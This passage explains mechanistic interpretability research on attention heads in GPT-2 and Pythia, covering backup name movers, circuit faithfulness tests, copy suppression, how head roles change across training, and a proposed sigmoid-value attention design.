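Path patching holds the other heads at their original outputs, while a knockout lets later heads respond. When the name movers were knocked out, several heads that normally contribute little began copying the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues called them backup name mover heads. Head 10.7 probably also helped compensate, because it suppresses less when the name movers aren't predicting "Mary".

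A head can therefore have a large direct effect and a small total effect. If it adds 2 to the correct name's lead, and later heads add 1.8 more than usual when it is removed, the lead falls by only 0.2. The direct effect describes what the head does in a normal run, and the total effect describes how much the model depends on it. A small drop after removing a head is weak evidence against a role that its weights and direct effect both support.

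Similarly, GPT-2 small could still do the task when any single MLP except the first was knocked out, but it failed when all the MLPs after the first were knocked out together.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of 26 heads as a whole against three criteria. It should do the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), include every part the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality). The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the most difficult tests.

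### Prompts that repeat both names

The circuit's proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains. This algorithm should fail when the prompt repeats the indirect object, and the full model chooses the wrong name more often on such prompts (23.4% of the time). *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) also tested the circuit.

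They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the usual prompt, so that both names appear twice. A second version adds another sentence about Mary, for three mentions in all. The table shows how far "Mary" was ahead of "John", averaged over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
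| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on the prompts that should have made it fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. Researchers run a circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with averages. On ordinary prompts, only John is repeated, so the original circuit includes paths from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition, but none from Mary's. On the altered prompts, the ablation therefore removes the evidence that Mary is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads then suppress only John, so the circuit favors Mary, the correct answer.

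In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second mentions of Mary and John, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John's as to Mary's. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attend to John's second mention even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still scores the right name higher on average.

When the researchers restored the paths from Mary's extra mentions, the circuit's results moved close to the full model's, with 77% of the full model's lead for two mentions and 79% for three. The new circuits used the same 26 heads, with 10 added paths for two mentions and 20 for three. Some reuse of heads was likely, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also checked every head's direct effect on the logits and found no new name movers. The evidence thus supports the roles of the individual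 heads better than it supports the algorithm meant to connect them.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. The right name's average lead over the wrong one was 2.83 when the right name came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the wrong name did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model choose.

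### Recalling facts or suppressing copies

A causal test can also succeed for a reason other than the proposed role. One example is Ortu and colleagues' experiment on heads 10.7 and 11.10, the supposed factual recall heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reproduced its result. Across 10,000 prompts that each contained a false statement, GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by 5 raised this to 5,032, and multiplying by 10 raised it to 5,274. Multiplying by 100 mostly produced answers that were neither the true nor the false word. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had little effect up to a factor of 10, so the result is specific to these heads.

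When the prompts stated the truth instead, the same change made GPT-2 give the true answer less often, because the heads suppress true words too. The share of true answers fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10.

The extra true answers on the false prompts therefore had to come from elsewhere, and often they were already in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as a product's name can contain the name of its maker. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false word. The gap between the two groups was much smaller for Pythia 6.9B, so that model seems to rely more on recall.

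The same study found that a head's average effect can be close to zero because its effects on different questions cancel out. In Pythia 6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favour the true answer in some categories of question and the false one in others. Their average effects on the difference between the two answers' logits over the whole dataset were 0.00 and 0.03, so ranking heads by average effect would discard both, even though the effect of 24.5 had a standard deviation of 0.78.

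### Roles across training and model size

A role can also move from one head to another. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked individual heads in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped behaving like one after about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

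To test whether the method of solving the indirect object task changed as well, they selected heads again at each checkpoint. A head had to score above 10% on a test of its function, such as the copy score, and ablating it had to reduce the right name's lead. They measured how much each step depended on the selected heads by dividing the effect of ablating them by the effect of ablating every component that could contribute to that step. For models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50% and showed no dramatic shifts after the circuit had formed. The ratios were above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads act on the logits.

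Selecting heads partly by their ablation effect makes high ratios more likely, but it didn't guarantee that the same kinds of head would keep explaining most of the effect, as they did. The circuits differed somewhat between model sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. A label such as "name mover" therefore seems to describe a function that is consistently present in these models, but researchers have to identify the head that performs it again for each model and checkpoint.

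Dahiya and Blondin's more recent experiments on training (2026) also used Pythia models. They found that heads that copy the wrong name develop before the head that suppresses it. Results outside the Pythia family are less consistent. McDougall and colleagues found no clear division in Llama-2 between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions, and they didn't study fine-tuning.

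### Building attention that is easier to read

All of these checks are attempts to understand a head after training. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, proposes changing the head so that its values are readable from the start. The main design adds one operation, a sigmoid function σ, which squeezes each coordinate of the value vector into the range from 0 to 1:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij σ(W_V x_j)

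Each coordinate can then serve as a detector, with 1 meaning a feature is present at the source and 0 meaning it is absent. The sigmoid also rules out nearly all the coordinate changes that would leave an ordinary head's behaviour the same.

Applying a nonlinearity σ to the values also means there is no single OV matrix, so analyses based on the eigenvalues and singular vectors of W_OV don't apply. An OV table can still be computed, with W_U W_O σ(W_V e) as the column for a token with vector e. The contributions of different sources also still add up once the attention weights are fixed.

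Oskin first tried to make a head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary. This failed because the heads learned to write the same thing regardless of context, roughly matching how common each word is. He therefore left W_O unconstrained and constrained the values instead. During training, one penalty pushes values towards 0 and another pushes them towards either end of the range. A second design combines pairs of detectors into "A and B" and "A and not B".

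He trained models with 125 million parameters and called a value coordinate selective if it varied with context and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for more than half of the tokens. The table shows results when every head uses the new design. The last two columns are for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower perplexity is better:

| Attention design | Selective coordinates | Accuracy | Perplexity |
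|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 25.4% | 109 |
| Sigmoid, first penalty only | 44% | 21.4% | 190 |
| Sigmoid, both penalties | 59% | 23.1% | 146 |
| Pairs of detectors, second penalty only | 56% | 23.7% | 144 |

Oskin describes the designs as about as good as an ordinary model, though he acknowledges that perplexity is higher when every head uses the sigmoid. Designs that converted only half the heads came closer to the ordinary model, and one did slightly better. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

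Only about half of the selective coordinates he sampled had a clear meaning. Some respond to recognisable groups, such as "body", "mind", "love" and "idea". Selectivity was much higher in deep layers than in shallow ones. When he combined the paired detectors with MLPs redesigned on similar principles, only 30–35% of the attention coordinates were selective, and most in the shallow layers were constant. In his worked example, this model continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The largest contribution from an attention head was 0.77, compared with 2.14 from an MLP unit, so the readable attention explains little of that prediction.

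The design doesn't change queries and keys, which Oskin considers already readable because anyone can plot an attention pattern. But a plot of where GPT-2's name movers attend doesn't show that they avoid John because of what the S-inhibition heads wrote. Finding such a cause in his models would take the same score margins and patching experiments. W_O is also unconstrained, so a name detector being active at "Mary" doesn't show whether the head will raise or lower the logit of "Mary".
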